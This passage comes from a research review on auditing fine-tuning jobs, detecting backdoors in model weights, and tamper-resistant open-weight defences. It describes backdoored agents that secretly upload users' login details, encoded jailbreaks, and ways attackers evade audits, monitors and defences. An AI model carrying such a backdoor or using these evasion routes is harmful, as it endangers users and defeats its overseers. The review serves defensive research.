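The training data often contain clues to the right form, so Egler and colleagues built an auditing agent that can examine both the data and the model. The agent is Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, with tools but no extra training. It can read single training examples, get a summary of the whole data set, question the original and trained models side by side, and run Python code. It can also run the 330 harmful requests, as they are or rewritten to suit the attack it suspects. The agent chooses each step itself and ends by giving the job a risk score from 0 to 10. The provider can then block any job that scores at or above a chosen threshold.

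In one audit, the agent read three training examples written in a private code, worked out the code, and used it to send a harmful request to both the original model and the trained one. The original model didn't understand the request. The trained model gave a harmful answer in the same code, which the agent decoded.

The researchers trained eight harmful and five harmless versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service. Some of the harmful versions answered dangerous requests under a certain system prompt or in code. Others had a backdoor or emergent misalignment. The researchers trained the harmless versions on two general instruction datasets, questions about proteins, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, for over 1,400 audits in total.

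The table shows the share of audits of harmful models that ended in an alarm. Each column uses a threshold that gives the stated rate of false positives (alarms on harmless models).

| Tools | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
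| The same, plus the rewritten test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus the summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these, plus Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The best detection rate at 1% false positives was 56.2%, or 90 of 160 audits. At zero false positives, the rate was 45.3% with a smaller set of tools and 6.2% with the full set. The extra tools helped the agent find more harm in the attackers' models but also led it to give some harmless models higher scores.

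These figures depend on very few harmless cases. Each set of tools had 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false positive rate means one audit. Removing Python from the full set cut detection from 56.2% to 4.2% at that rate, but hardly changed it at 5%. The two sets of tools were also equal on a measure of how well the scores separate harmful from harmless models overall. The drop therefore probably comes from one or two harmless models that happened to get a top score, and the 56.2% could easily have been much lower or somewhat higher.

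Even if the 100 audits were independent, one false alarm would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of about 5%. The audits weren't independent, because they covered only five models. Five models can't represent the thousands of varied jobs customers run. The researchers also set the threshold using the same audits they used to measure the result.

Some of the flags counted as false alarms may have been correct, because a customer who means no harm can still produce an unsafe model. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers weren't much use. The insecure code for education also counted as harmless, but Dubiński and colleagues later found that such training can leave an accidental trigger in the model.

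Repeating the audit improves detection. Egler and colleagues had an agent audit a job ten times, then gave the reports to another copy of the agent, which investigated further and set the final score. When the agents could only read the training data and question both models, this raised the detection rate at zero false positives from 5.6% to 49.4%. A single audit with those tools took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average training job cost $120. Ten audits and a final review would add roughly a tenth to the cost of an average job.

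The average also overstates the protection, because an attacker would choose the attack that the agent misses most often. With all its tools, the agent caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. An attacker could also write training examples to mislead the agent. The researchers' attempts to distract it failed, but they expect that a more skilled attacker might succeed. A stronger model would probably be a better auditor than Claude Sonnet 4, but it could also help an attacker design a job that gets past the audit.

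### What an alarm is worth

Harmful jobs are probably rare, and this makes even a good detector's alarms unreliable. Let t be the share of harmful jobs that it catches, f the share of harmless jobs that it wrongly flags, and h the share of all jobs that are harmful. Then

share of alarms that are right = th / (th + f(1 − h))

Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs and 10 of them are harmful, so h is 0.001. With a 56.2% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, the agent catches about 6 of the 10 harmful jobs and also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so about 1 in 19 flagged jobs is harmful.

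If the actual false positive rate were 5%, the agent would still catch 6 harmful jobs but would raise about 500 false alarms, so 1 alarm in 90 would be correct. If 100 of the 10,000 jobs were harmful and the false positive rate were 1%, the agent would catch 56 of them and raise 99 false alarms, so more than a third of the alarms would be correct. The provider doesn't know which case applies, because it can't count the harmful jobs it has missed.

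Settings that raised no false alarms in 100 audits could still have a false alarm rate of up to 3%, which would mean 300 false alarms in 10,000 jobs.

An alarm is still a good reason to look more closely. Suppose a human reviewer examines the 106 flagged jobs, correctly identifies nine in ten of the harmful ones, and mistakes one in twenty of the harmless ones for harmful. The reviewer would then label about ten jobs harmful, and about half of those labels would be correct. At an hour per job, the reviews would take 106 hours for every 10,000 jobs submitted, which a large provider could manage.

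The reviewer never sees the four harmful jobs that raised no alarm. If the agent misses 44% of attempts, an attacker who can keep opening new accounts needs an average of 2.3 attempts to get a job through. Inspection at this level can't replace restrictions, but it works well with them, because customer vetting makes new accounts harder to get and a cap on training limits what a missed job can do.

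### Comparing a model with the original

An inspector who doesn't have the training data can still compare the trained model with the original. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) did this for poisoning that needs no trigger word. The poisoned model inserts the attacker's chosen content into its answers whenever it does a certain kind of task, such as writing poetry.

Their method first gives both models the same text from 141 kinds of task, measures how much the models' next-token predictions differ, and keeps the three tasks with the largest differences. It then collects answers to those tasks and looks for wording that appears in at least 60% of the trained model's answers and in none of the original's. One poisoned model used the word "Guatemala" in 87% of its verses.

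The method identified the right task in 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models and falsely flagged 1 of 30 clean models. Many of the attacks it missed were weak. It identified the right task in 45 of the 53 models that produced the planted content at least 60% of the time.

The inspector needs the original model as a baseline. With the correct task supplied, the second stage raised no false alarms in 430 tests on clean models, but it raised 96 when Sun and colleagues removed the comparison with the original's answers. The method also relies on the inspector's list of tasks including the poisoned one. When the researchers took that task off the list, the method passed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

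*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a way to get a trained model to report what it has learned, by attaching an adapter trained for that purpose. The researchers tried it on nine models that answered harmful requests in code and otherwise behaved normally. The adapter had not been trained on anything like this. Each run produced five guesses about the model's hidden behaviour, and in 57.8% of runs one of the guesses was right. An inspector would also need to know how often the method wrongly reports a hidden behaviour in a harmless model, which this figure does not measure.

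### Reading the change in weights

A backdoor is in the weights even when nobody uses its trigger, so an inspector might find it without guessing the trigger. But harmless fine-tuning changes the weights too. Three studies from late 2026 test ways to tell backdoors from harmless changes.

#### A one-page summary

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) imagined a company that pays a supplier to improve a small coding model. When a prompt contained a secret phrase, the backdoored versions sent web requests to the wrong place by replacing addresses ending in "test" with addresses ending in "invalid".

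A program turns the weight change into one page of text. For each of 115 tokens taken from sample answers, it feeds the token's internal representation through part of the model's last layer, once with the old weights and once with the new. A table then lists the five tokens that the difference favours most and how often clean reference models show the same result. On a typical page from a backdoored model, one row showed that the update favoured "invalid" where the model was about to write "test". A second table lists tokens affected by the largest changes in every layer. GPT-6 Astra reads the page and a brief stating what the supplier was supposed to change, then judges whether the update does anything else that affects security.

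It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models (2.2%). When Bulut removed the rows that showed the backdoor, it flagged none of the 47. With a brief in which the company had asked for the new addresses, it flagged only one. So its verdicts seem to depend on the right evidence.

The method has narrow limits:

- It flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. Training them had left the relevant part of the last layer unchanged, so one of the page's two tables was empty. This is a serious gap for any provider that serves customers' models as adapters.
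- It flagged 6 of 15 models that sent an extra request, and none of 12 that changed one character of the address. Another language model proposed two further harmful changes, and the method flagged 2 of the 16 models that made them.
- The models had only 270 million weights. A small trial with 1 billion weights went well, with 9 of 9 backdoored models flagged and none of 27 clean ones.

A simple program that looked for a new word in an address also flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models, along with 26 of the 320 clean ones. Running the model worked at least as well as reading the weights. GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters when it was given a page comparing the two models' predictions on six ordinary tasks. These backdoors left traces in the models' predictions even without the trigger, and a more careful attacker might avoid leaving them.

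#### SilentCall and weight drift

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a more dangerous backdoor. Once the date in the system prompt reached 2026, the agent did what the user asked and also ran a command to upload the user's login details. It did this on at least 99.6% of requests with the trigger and at most 0.6% without it. In the main test, its replies never mentioned the upload, although the original model mentioned the same upload over 90% of the time when the researchers inserted it. Standard tests of safety and factual accuracy didn't distinguish the backdoored agents from harmless ones.

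One of their tests measures how far the weights have drifted from the original model. For each block of weights, let F₀(x) be the share of the original weights that are no larger than x, and F(x) the same share after training. The drift is the largest gap between the two:

D = max |F(x) − F₀(x)|

The score for the whole model is the largest D among its blocks. Pallakonda and colleagues compared each backdoored agent with a harmless one they trained the same way on the same conversations, but without the poisoned copies.

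| Model | Drift, harmless training | Drift, backdoored | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |

The harmless 8B model drifted four times as far as the backdoored 4B model, so no fixed limit on drift would work. An inspector has to train a harmless model for comparison, which requires knowing how the suspect model was trained. A dishonest publisher can misstate this in the model's documentation, and the researchers didn't test how large an error the method tolerates. They also had only one harmless model of each size, so they couldn't measure how much drift varies between harmless models. Without that, it's hard to say whether a ratio of 1.46 is suspicious.

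In another test, which needs no such comparison, the researchers ran the agents on ordinary requests at a high temperature, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random. At the highest temperature they tried, the backdoored agents ran the malicious command on 2–4% of requests, and the harmless ones never did. The researchers recognised the command because they had planted it, but an inspector would need a way to spot an unfamiliar one.

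#### TRACE

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, looked for training that removes refusals. Their method, TRACE, compares a model's weight change with those of reference models made from the same original. Some of the references learned to comply with harmful requests, some to refuse them, and some to do ordinary tasks. Let H be the average weight change of the first group, and N the average for the other two groups, with equal weight for each. TRACE finds the amounts a and b, neither below zero, that best reproduce the suspect's weight change, and then computes a score s:

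Δθ ≈ aH + bN

s = a / (a + b)

If the best fit is a = 0.3 and b = 0.9, the score is 0.25. The score rises with the share of training data that is harmful, but a score of 0.25 doesn't mean that a quarter of the data was harmful. Bao and colleagues trained 760 versions of four open-weight models on data that ranged from 0% to 100% harmful. For each model, ranking the versions by score gave almost the same order as ranking them by harmful share, with correlations of 0.986 to 0.992.

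The score could have reflected harmful subject matter rather than compliance. To check, the researchers trained pairs of models on identical requests, one model with compliant answers and the other with refusals. The score rose with the number of harmful requests only when the answers complied.

One measure of a detection method is how often it ranks a randomly chosen harmful model above a randomly chosen harmless one, where guessing would give 0.5. On this measure, TRACE scored between 0.91 and 1.00 in four settings, including one with data unlike the references. *CANARY* (2026) describes a rival method that compares the models' internal activity on ordinary prompts without generating any text. It scored between 0.66 and 0.73 in the same four settings. This measure doesn't give the false alarm rate at a particular threshold, which a provider would need for the calculation above.

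TRACE scored 0.23 on backdoors, which is worse than guessing, because it usually rated backdoored models as less harmful than clean ones. Adding 24 reference models with the same kind of backdoor raised the average score to 0.72, with results from 0.56 to 0.99 depending on the original model. An inspector would therefore need to know roughly what kind of attack to expect, and even then might miss it.

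### When the attacker supplies the weights

Each of the three weight-based methods depends on some cooperation from the attacker, or on some ignorance.

| Method | What the inspector needs | What it assumes about the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| One-page summary | The original model, clean reference models and a correct brief | Doesn't know the method, and plants a backdoor of a kind the page can show |
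| Weight drift | The original model and a harmless model trained in the same way | Describes the training truthfully |
| TRACE | The original model and several sets of reference models | Trains for a kind of harm that the references cover |

All three also assume that the supplied weights haven't been altered to hide a harmful change. *Symmetry Defeats Auditing* (Merrill and Medley, 2026) showed that someone who supplies a model's weights can disguise such a change. On seven models, this cut detection by introspection adapters from 100% to at most 20% without noticeably altering the models' output.

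This problem is much smaller for a fine-tuning service, because the provider trains the model itself. Providers that let customers upload finished adapters lack this advantage, as do websites that host other people's models and companies that buy models from suppliers. They could ask for the training data, repeat the training and use the resulting model. But that costs as much as the original job, and they would still have to decide whether the data are safe.

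Users can also check what a model does while it runs. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor for AI agents in which a small classifier rates every command and sends the riskiest to a language model, which judges whether the user's request justifies them. The monitor needs no access to the weights. In a test, it caught every malicious command and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones, but the malicious commands were all the same, so the result doesn't show how well it would recognise others. If an agent ran 1,000 legitimate commands a day, the monitor would raise about 17 false alarms, and the user might soon start approving flagged commands without looking.

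## Making released weights resist retraining

Once a developer has published a model's weights, any remaining protection has to be in the weights. The developer has one chance to put it there, and an attacker can study the result before choosing how to train. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a model's safeguards survive that training.

A developer can't stop people from retraining weights it has released, but it may be able to keep them from ending up with a model that is both harmful and capable. *A Few Steps Further*, the May 2026 study by Zloczower and colleagues, counts an attack as successful only if the altered model complies with harmful requests and is still capable. A defence therefore works if it keeps the model safe or leaves it useless to the attacker. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to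 make harmful fine-tuning take more effort than it is worth.

### Anchoring and self-destruction

Zloczower and colleagues sorted fifteen defences into two strategies. Twelve use anchoring, which tries to keep the model safe by stopping harmful training from working. The other strategy, self-destruction, lets the harmful training work but makes it damage the model's general abilities.

All fifteen start from an ordinary loss for safe and useful behaviour. They add to it in four ways, which Zloczower and colleagues call loss templates.

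| Template | What the developer trains for | What can defeat it | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | Safe behaviour that survives any small change to the weights or internal activity | A larger change | Vaccine, VAA |
| Information removal | Internal activity on harmful requests that resembles random noise | Training that rebuilds the missing structure | RepNoise |
| Look-ahead | A chosen outcome after a simulated attack | A longer or different attack | Booster, TAR, CTRAP |
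| Coupling trap | A link between learning harmful answers and losing ordinary abilities | Training that breaks the link | SEAM, SDD |

With each template, the developer has to guess what the attacker will do, and nothing enforces the guess after the release.

### Simulating the attack before release

Look-ahead defences make the guess explicit by attacking the model during its own safety training. Their loss is

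L(θ) = A(θ) + λR(θ'), where θ' = SimAttack(θ)

Here A is the ordinary loss for safe and useful behaviour, θ' is the weights after a simulated attack on θ, and R is a penalty for whatever the developer doesn't want to find in those weights. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Booster, an anchoring defence, simulates a single gradient step on harmful examples. Let H(θ) be the loss on those examples, which falls as the model learns to comply. Booster penalises the size of the fall:

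R = H(θ) − H(θ') ≈ α‖∇H(θ)‖

where α is the length of the simulated step and ‖∇H(θ)‖ is the steepness of the harmful loss at θ. If the step lowers H from 3.0 to 2.6, the penalty is 0.4. Reducing the penalty moves the model to a place where the harmful loss is nearly flat, so an attacker's first steps should teach it very little.

The flat stretch may end. Suppose a model has one weight, and the harmful loss has a slope of 0.01 for the first unit of distance and a slope of 1 after that. With a learning rate of 0.1, the attacker needs 1,000 steps to cross the first unit and only 10 to cross the next. A developer who tested the defence for 500 steps would see almost no damage. An attacker who raised the learning rate tenfold would cross the first unit in 100 steps. Zloczower and colleagues suggest a plateau like this as one possible mechanism, but it may not apply to every anchoring defence.

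The same formula can make a model self-destruct if the developer chooses a different penalty. CTRAP also simulates one harmful training step, but then trains the altered model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error token. If this works, an attacker who takes a similar step ends up with a model that no longer works.

### A defence that damages the model

Self-degraded defence (SDD) aims for the same outcome without simulating an attack. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SDD*, paired about 8,000 harmful requests with good answers to unrelated questions. For example, a request about how to kill a person might be paired with instructions for making coffee. They used a second model to compare each request with its answer, and replaced any answer that was too close in meaning. Then they fine-tuned the model on the pairs using ordinary supervised training.

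SDD relies on the fact that raising the probability of a harmful answer necessarily lowers the probability of the model's current answer to the same request. In an ordinary safe model, the current answer is a refusal, which the attacker wants to remove anyway. A model trained with SDD gives a fluent, informative answer instead, so the attack should make it worse at fluent, informative answers in general.

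It isn't obvious that this must happen, since the attack might teach the model to answer the question it was asked and still give coffee instructions when asked for them. Chen and colleagues give a mathematical argument, but they treat a language model as a simple classifier, so the experiments are better evidence.

In those experiments, Llama-2-7b-chat was fine-tuned on 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples. The share of replies with the highest harmfulness rating stayed at 0% for the SDD model but reached about 80% for the undefended model. SDD was less effective on the version of Llama-2-7b without safety training, where 18.1% of replies got the highest rating after 100 examples. Harmful fine-tuning also lowered the SDD chat model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 47.0% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Harmless fine-tuning raised it slightly, to 49.1%.

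As a side effect, the model answers dangerous requests with irrelevant text instead of declining them. Chen and colleagues made a variant that refuses first and then gives the irrelevant answer.

### Three passes instead of a hundred examples

Zloczower and colleagues tested whether such results last if the attacker keeps training. They applied six defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They then trained every defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes at each of three learning rates, which made 72 runs of 3,375 gradient steps each. For comparison, they attacked the undefended models in the same way.

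At 21 points in each run, the researchers gave the model 1,000 harmful requests that weren't in the training data. The StrongREJECT judge, a language model trained to score such replies, rated each one from 0 to 1 by how useful it was for the harmful request. The researchers measured capability as the model's average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests.

All 72 models were more harmful at the end than at release. The mean rise was 0.372, and individual rises ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. The mean is more informative than the count because a rise of 0.022 matters little in practice. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528. The defences, including SDD, made almost no difference to how harmful that model became.

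Other runs turned out differently. These are from the highest learning rate:

| Model | Defence | Harmfulness at the end | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Vaccine | 0.393 | 45.1% | 53.7% |
| Zephyr-7B | CTRAP | 0.521 | 57.4% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | VAA | 0.241 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | VAA | 0.069 or less | 42.5% | 37.8% |

The attack on Llama-2-7B worked completely, making the model both more harmful and more capable. With CTRAP, the attacker got a compliant model that had lost about seven percentage points of accuracy, which is far short of self-destruction. VAA did much better. On Qwen3-8B, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell, and by the end the model was roughly as accurate as guessing. On Zephyr-7B, VAA kept harmfulness at or below 0.069 at every learning rate. But honest users would have received a much less capable model,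 since Zephyr's capability at release was 42.5% with the defense and 66.4% without it.

The experiment may understate or overstate how long the defences last. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once. They tested no information-removal defence and adapted SAM-unlearning from a different task, so a better version of some defence might have lasted longer. But they used only one data set and one training objective, and they didn't try mixing ordinary tasks into the harmful data, which an attacker could do to preserve the model's abilities. They also don't know whether VAA would have survived a fourth pass.

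Their result fits other outside tests. Casper and colleagues note that the developers of a defence often report that it resists thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but that when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred training steps.

### Training against longer attacks

If short simulated attacks are the weakness, a developer could simulate longer ones. This is expensive, because a look-ahead defence normally repeats the simulation for every step of its own training. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), published in June by researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere, introduced a method called PATCHER that avoids most of the repetition:

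1. Copy the model and train the copy on harmful data for 300 steps.
2. Record how far the weights moved, δ = θ' − θ. This is the attack vector.
3. Train the original model for 1,000 steps to give safe replies both with and without δ added to its weights.
4. Start again from the new weights, for 15 rounds in all.

The loss in step 3 is

L(θ) = ½S(θ + δ) + ½S(θ)

where S is the loss on harmful requests paired with safe replies. One simulated attack serves for 1,000 steps of defence, so the whole process takes a little over twice as long as ordinary safety training. The length of the simulation matters. With 50 steps the defence was weak, it improved quickly up to 300, and further steps added less.

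The researchers then attacked Qwen2.5-1.5B by retraining all its weights for 2,000 steps on data that was one-fifth harmful and four-fifths school mathematics. On one set of harmful requests, PATCHER cut the share of harmful replies from 56.0% to 18.2%. That is a drop of 38 percentage points; the 67.5% reduction given in the paper's summary is relative. On the larger Llama-3-8B, the share fell from 90.7% to 56.4%, so more than half the requests still got harmful replies.

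They also varied the attack more than most developers of defences do. The percentages below are for Qwen2.5-1.5B, averaged over three sets of harmful requests.

| Attack | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| The main test | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| Harmful data from a different source | 57.5% | 48.1% |
| General instructions mixed in instead of mathematics | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| A different optimiser | 55.7% | 44.9% |
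| A higher learning rate | 79.9% | 64.4% |
| A loss that also pushes down refusals | 40.7% | 42.1% |

PATCHER helped most against attacks like the ones it had simulated. It lost most of its advantage when the researchers changed the source of the harmful data, and it had no advantage when they used the loss that makes refusals less likely. An attacker who can try several methods would choose one from the lower rows of the table.

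PATCHER's advantage persisted when the researchers ran the attack for more steps on the same data, the kind of pressure that weakened the six older defences. But the advantage shrank as the data set grew. The main attack was also lighter than its 2,000 steps suggest. At four examples per step, it showed the model 8,000 examples, about 1,600 of them harmful. Each run by Zloczower and colleagues showed its model 27,000 examples, all harmful, although those runs trained only an adapter. Nobody has yet run that longer test on PATCHER.

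### Blocking the gradient

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, published in August, took another approach and tried to stop harmful examples from producing a useful gradient at all. They add a fixed layer after the model's last ordinary one. To build it, they record the model's internal activity, h, on about 100 harmful examples and look for directions in which that activity is close to zero. These directions make up what mathematicians call a null space. A matrix W keeps only the part of h that lies along them, and the layer computes

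r(h) = ‖hW‖ / ‖h‖

If r(h) is at or below a threshold, no gradient passes back to the rest of the model; otherwise, training continues as usual.

Suppose the activity has two coordinates, and harmful examples use only the first. W then keeps only the second. Activity of (3, 0) gives a ratio of 0, so the layer blocks the gradient. Activity of (3, 4) gives a ratio of 4/5, so the gradient passes. A further fixed step reverses the layer's effect on the model's output, so the answers don't change.

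In tests on Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B with three sets of harmful data, fine-tuning the defended models didn't raise their rate of harmful replies. On one set, the defended Llama stayed at 1% while the undefended one went from 1% to 74%. On the hardest set, the defensive layer also blocked 21% of safe examples for Qwen and 31% for Llama, so honest users would lose some of their training.

These attacks varied little. Each used about 100 harmful examples, all from the collection that Huang and colleagues had used to build the layer or set its threshold. They don't state how many steps the attacks lasted. When they continued training on unfamiliar data with a large learning rate, the share of harmful examples that the layer blocked fell from 100% to 0%.

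The attacker could also remove the layer, which is a bigger problem. Because the two fixed steps cancel out, removing them leaves the model's answers unchanged and lets it train normally. Huang and colleagues exclude this attack by assuming that the developer can protect the layer, for example by encrypting it or merging it into neighbouring computation, but they have made only a preliminary attempt at merging. The results therefore apply to a partly protected model and provide little evidence about one whose weights are fully public.

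A developer could make the assumption true by keeping some layers on its own servers and releasing the rest. Casper and colleagues discuss this as a step toward full release, since users can't run such a model independently. Splitting the model also slows it down, because the two parts have to communicate for every token, and if the hidden part is small, attackers may be able to reconstruct it.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

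All these defences are meant to restrict access to dangerous material the model has already learned. A developer can instead leave that material out of the pre-training data.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering out text related to biological threats. The filtered models did worse on questions about dangerous biology, and the effect was hard to reverse. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) puts the further training needed at up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, far more than the several hundred steps that defences added after pre-training usually withstand. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, according to Casper and colleagues (including O'Brien), but it also discarded many harmless documents.

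An attacker may still be able to afford training on 305 million tokens, since leading models train on at least 30,000 times as many. Casper and colleagues point out that even an attack of thousands of steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding enough good text on the forbidden subject could be harder than paying for the computation, but nobody knows how much of an obstacle it is.

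In the protein study from October 2026, researchers left viral proteins out of the training data for models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The models became worse at tasks involving viral proteins, and the larger ones lost the most. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of their performance, though larger models needed more computation.

#### Suppressing the subject during pre-training

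Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, asked whether a developer could go beyond filtering. They filtered medical text out of the main training data, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and alternated normal training with steps that made the model worse at the subject. Those steps reverse the sign in the usual formula:

θ' = θ + η∇L(θ)

so the loss on the unwanted text goes up instead of down. For a model with 1 billion weights, an attacker then needed over 20 times as many medical tokens to match an unfiltered model as they would have needed after filtering alone. Stronger suppression also made the model somewhat worse at predicting the text it was meant to learn, but this cost shrank relative to the benefit as models grew.

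Even a twentyfold increase in cost may not deter anyone if the attack was cheap. A $200 attack would cost $4,000, and only the first attacker has to pay, because everyone else can download the retrained model.

#### Is the knowledge missing, or just slow to return?

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions what the filtering experiments measured by showing that a model can lack harmful knowledge and still learn it quickly. In a specially constructed case, a model whose weights contain no information about a harmful data set can recover the harmful ability in one gradient step.

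A model that has dangerous knowledge can look resistant to retraining if the developer rewrites its weights in a form that trains slowly. Suppose the model uses a weight w but stores it as u, with w = u/100. Its answers stay the same. But the gradient for u is a hundredth of the gradient for w, and any change in u moves w by only a hundredth as much, so a step with the same learning rate moves w one ten-thousandth as far. An attacker who noticed this could undo it by rescaling the weights.

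The October paper's experiment was more elaborate but had a similar outcome. By changing how an unfiltered model represented its weights, the researchers easily reproduced the apparent resistance of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model. They conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance after accounting for this effect. Filtering may still be useful, since the filtered model lacks the knowledge when the attacker first downloads it. But the result means that a count of steps or tokens under one training method is weak evidence of how long a better attack would take. The same doubt applies to the DETER result, which is also a count of tokens.

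#### What filtering can't protect

Filtering works for knowledge that a developer can identify and cut out. Casper and colleagues conclude that it can give lasting protection when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets a narrow scientific topic or a tendency such as toxicity or refusal. A developer can't filter out a model's general willingness to comply, because a useful model has to follow instructions. Fraud, harassment and propaganda require little specialist knowledge, so a filtered model could still help with them if an attacker removed its refusals.

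Hacking knowledge is difficult to filter out for a different reason. The knowledge that helps someone break into a network also helps others defend it, so removing it would make the model much less useful to honest users. How well filtering works also depends on how the developer does it. Casper and colleagues describe OpenAI's filtering of the data for gpt-oss as ineffective.

Filtering the training data helps with memorised text, because a model can't repeat a book or an email address that it was never trained on. It offers no similar protection against backdoors, which an attacker can add later by training the model on their own data.

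An attacker may also be able to supply the missing knowledge without any training. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model lacking knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when the prompt included a textbook or scientific paper with the answer. Some methods of removing knowledge after pre-training blocked this, but fine-tuning undid them. Models increasingly come with web search tools, so an attacker wouldn't need to find the paper first. A model without knowledge of the subject may search less effectively, as human beginners do, but nobody had tested this directly in large models when Casper and colleagues wrote their review.
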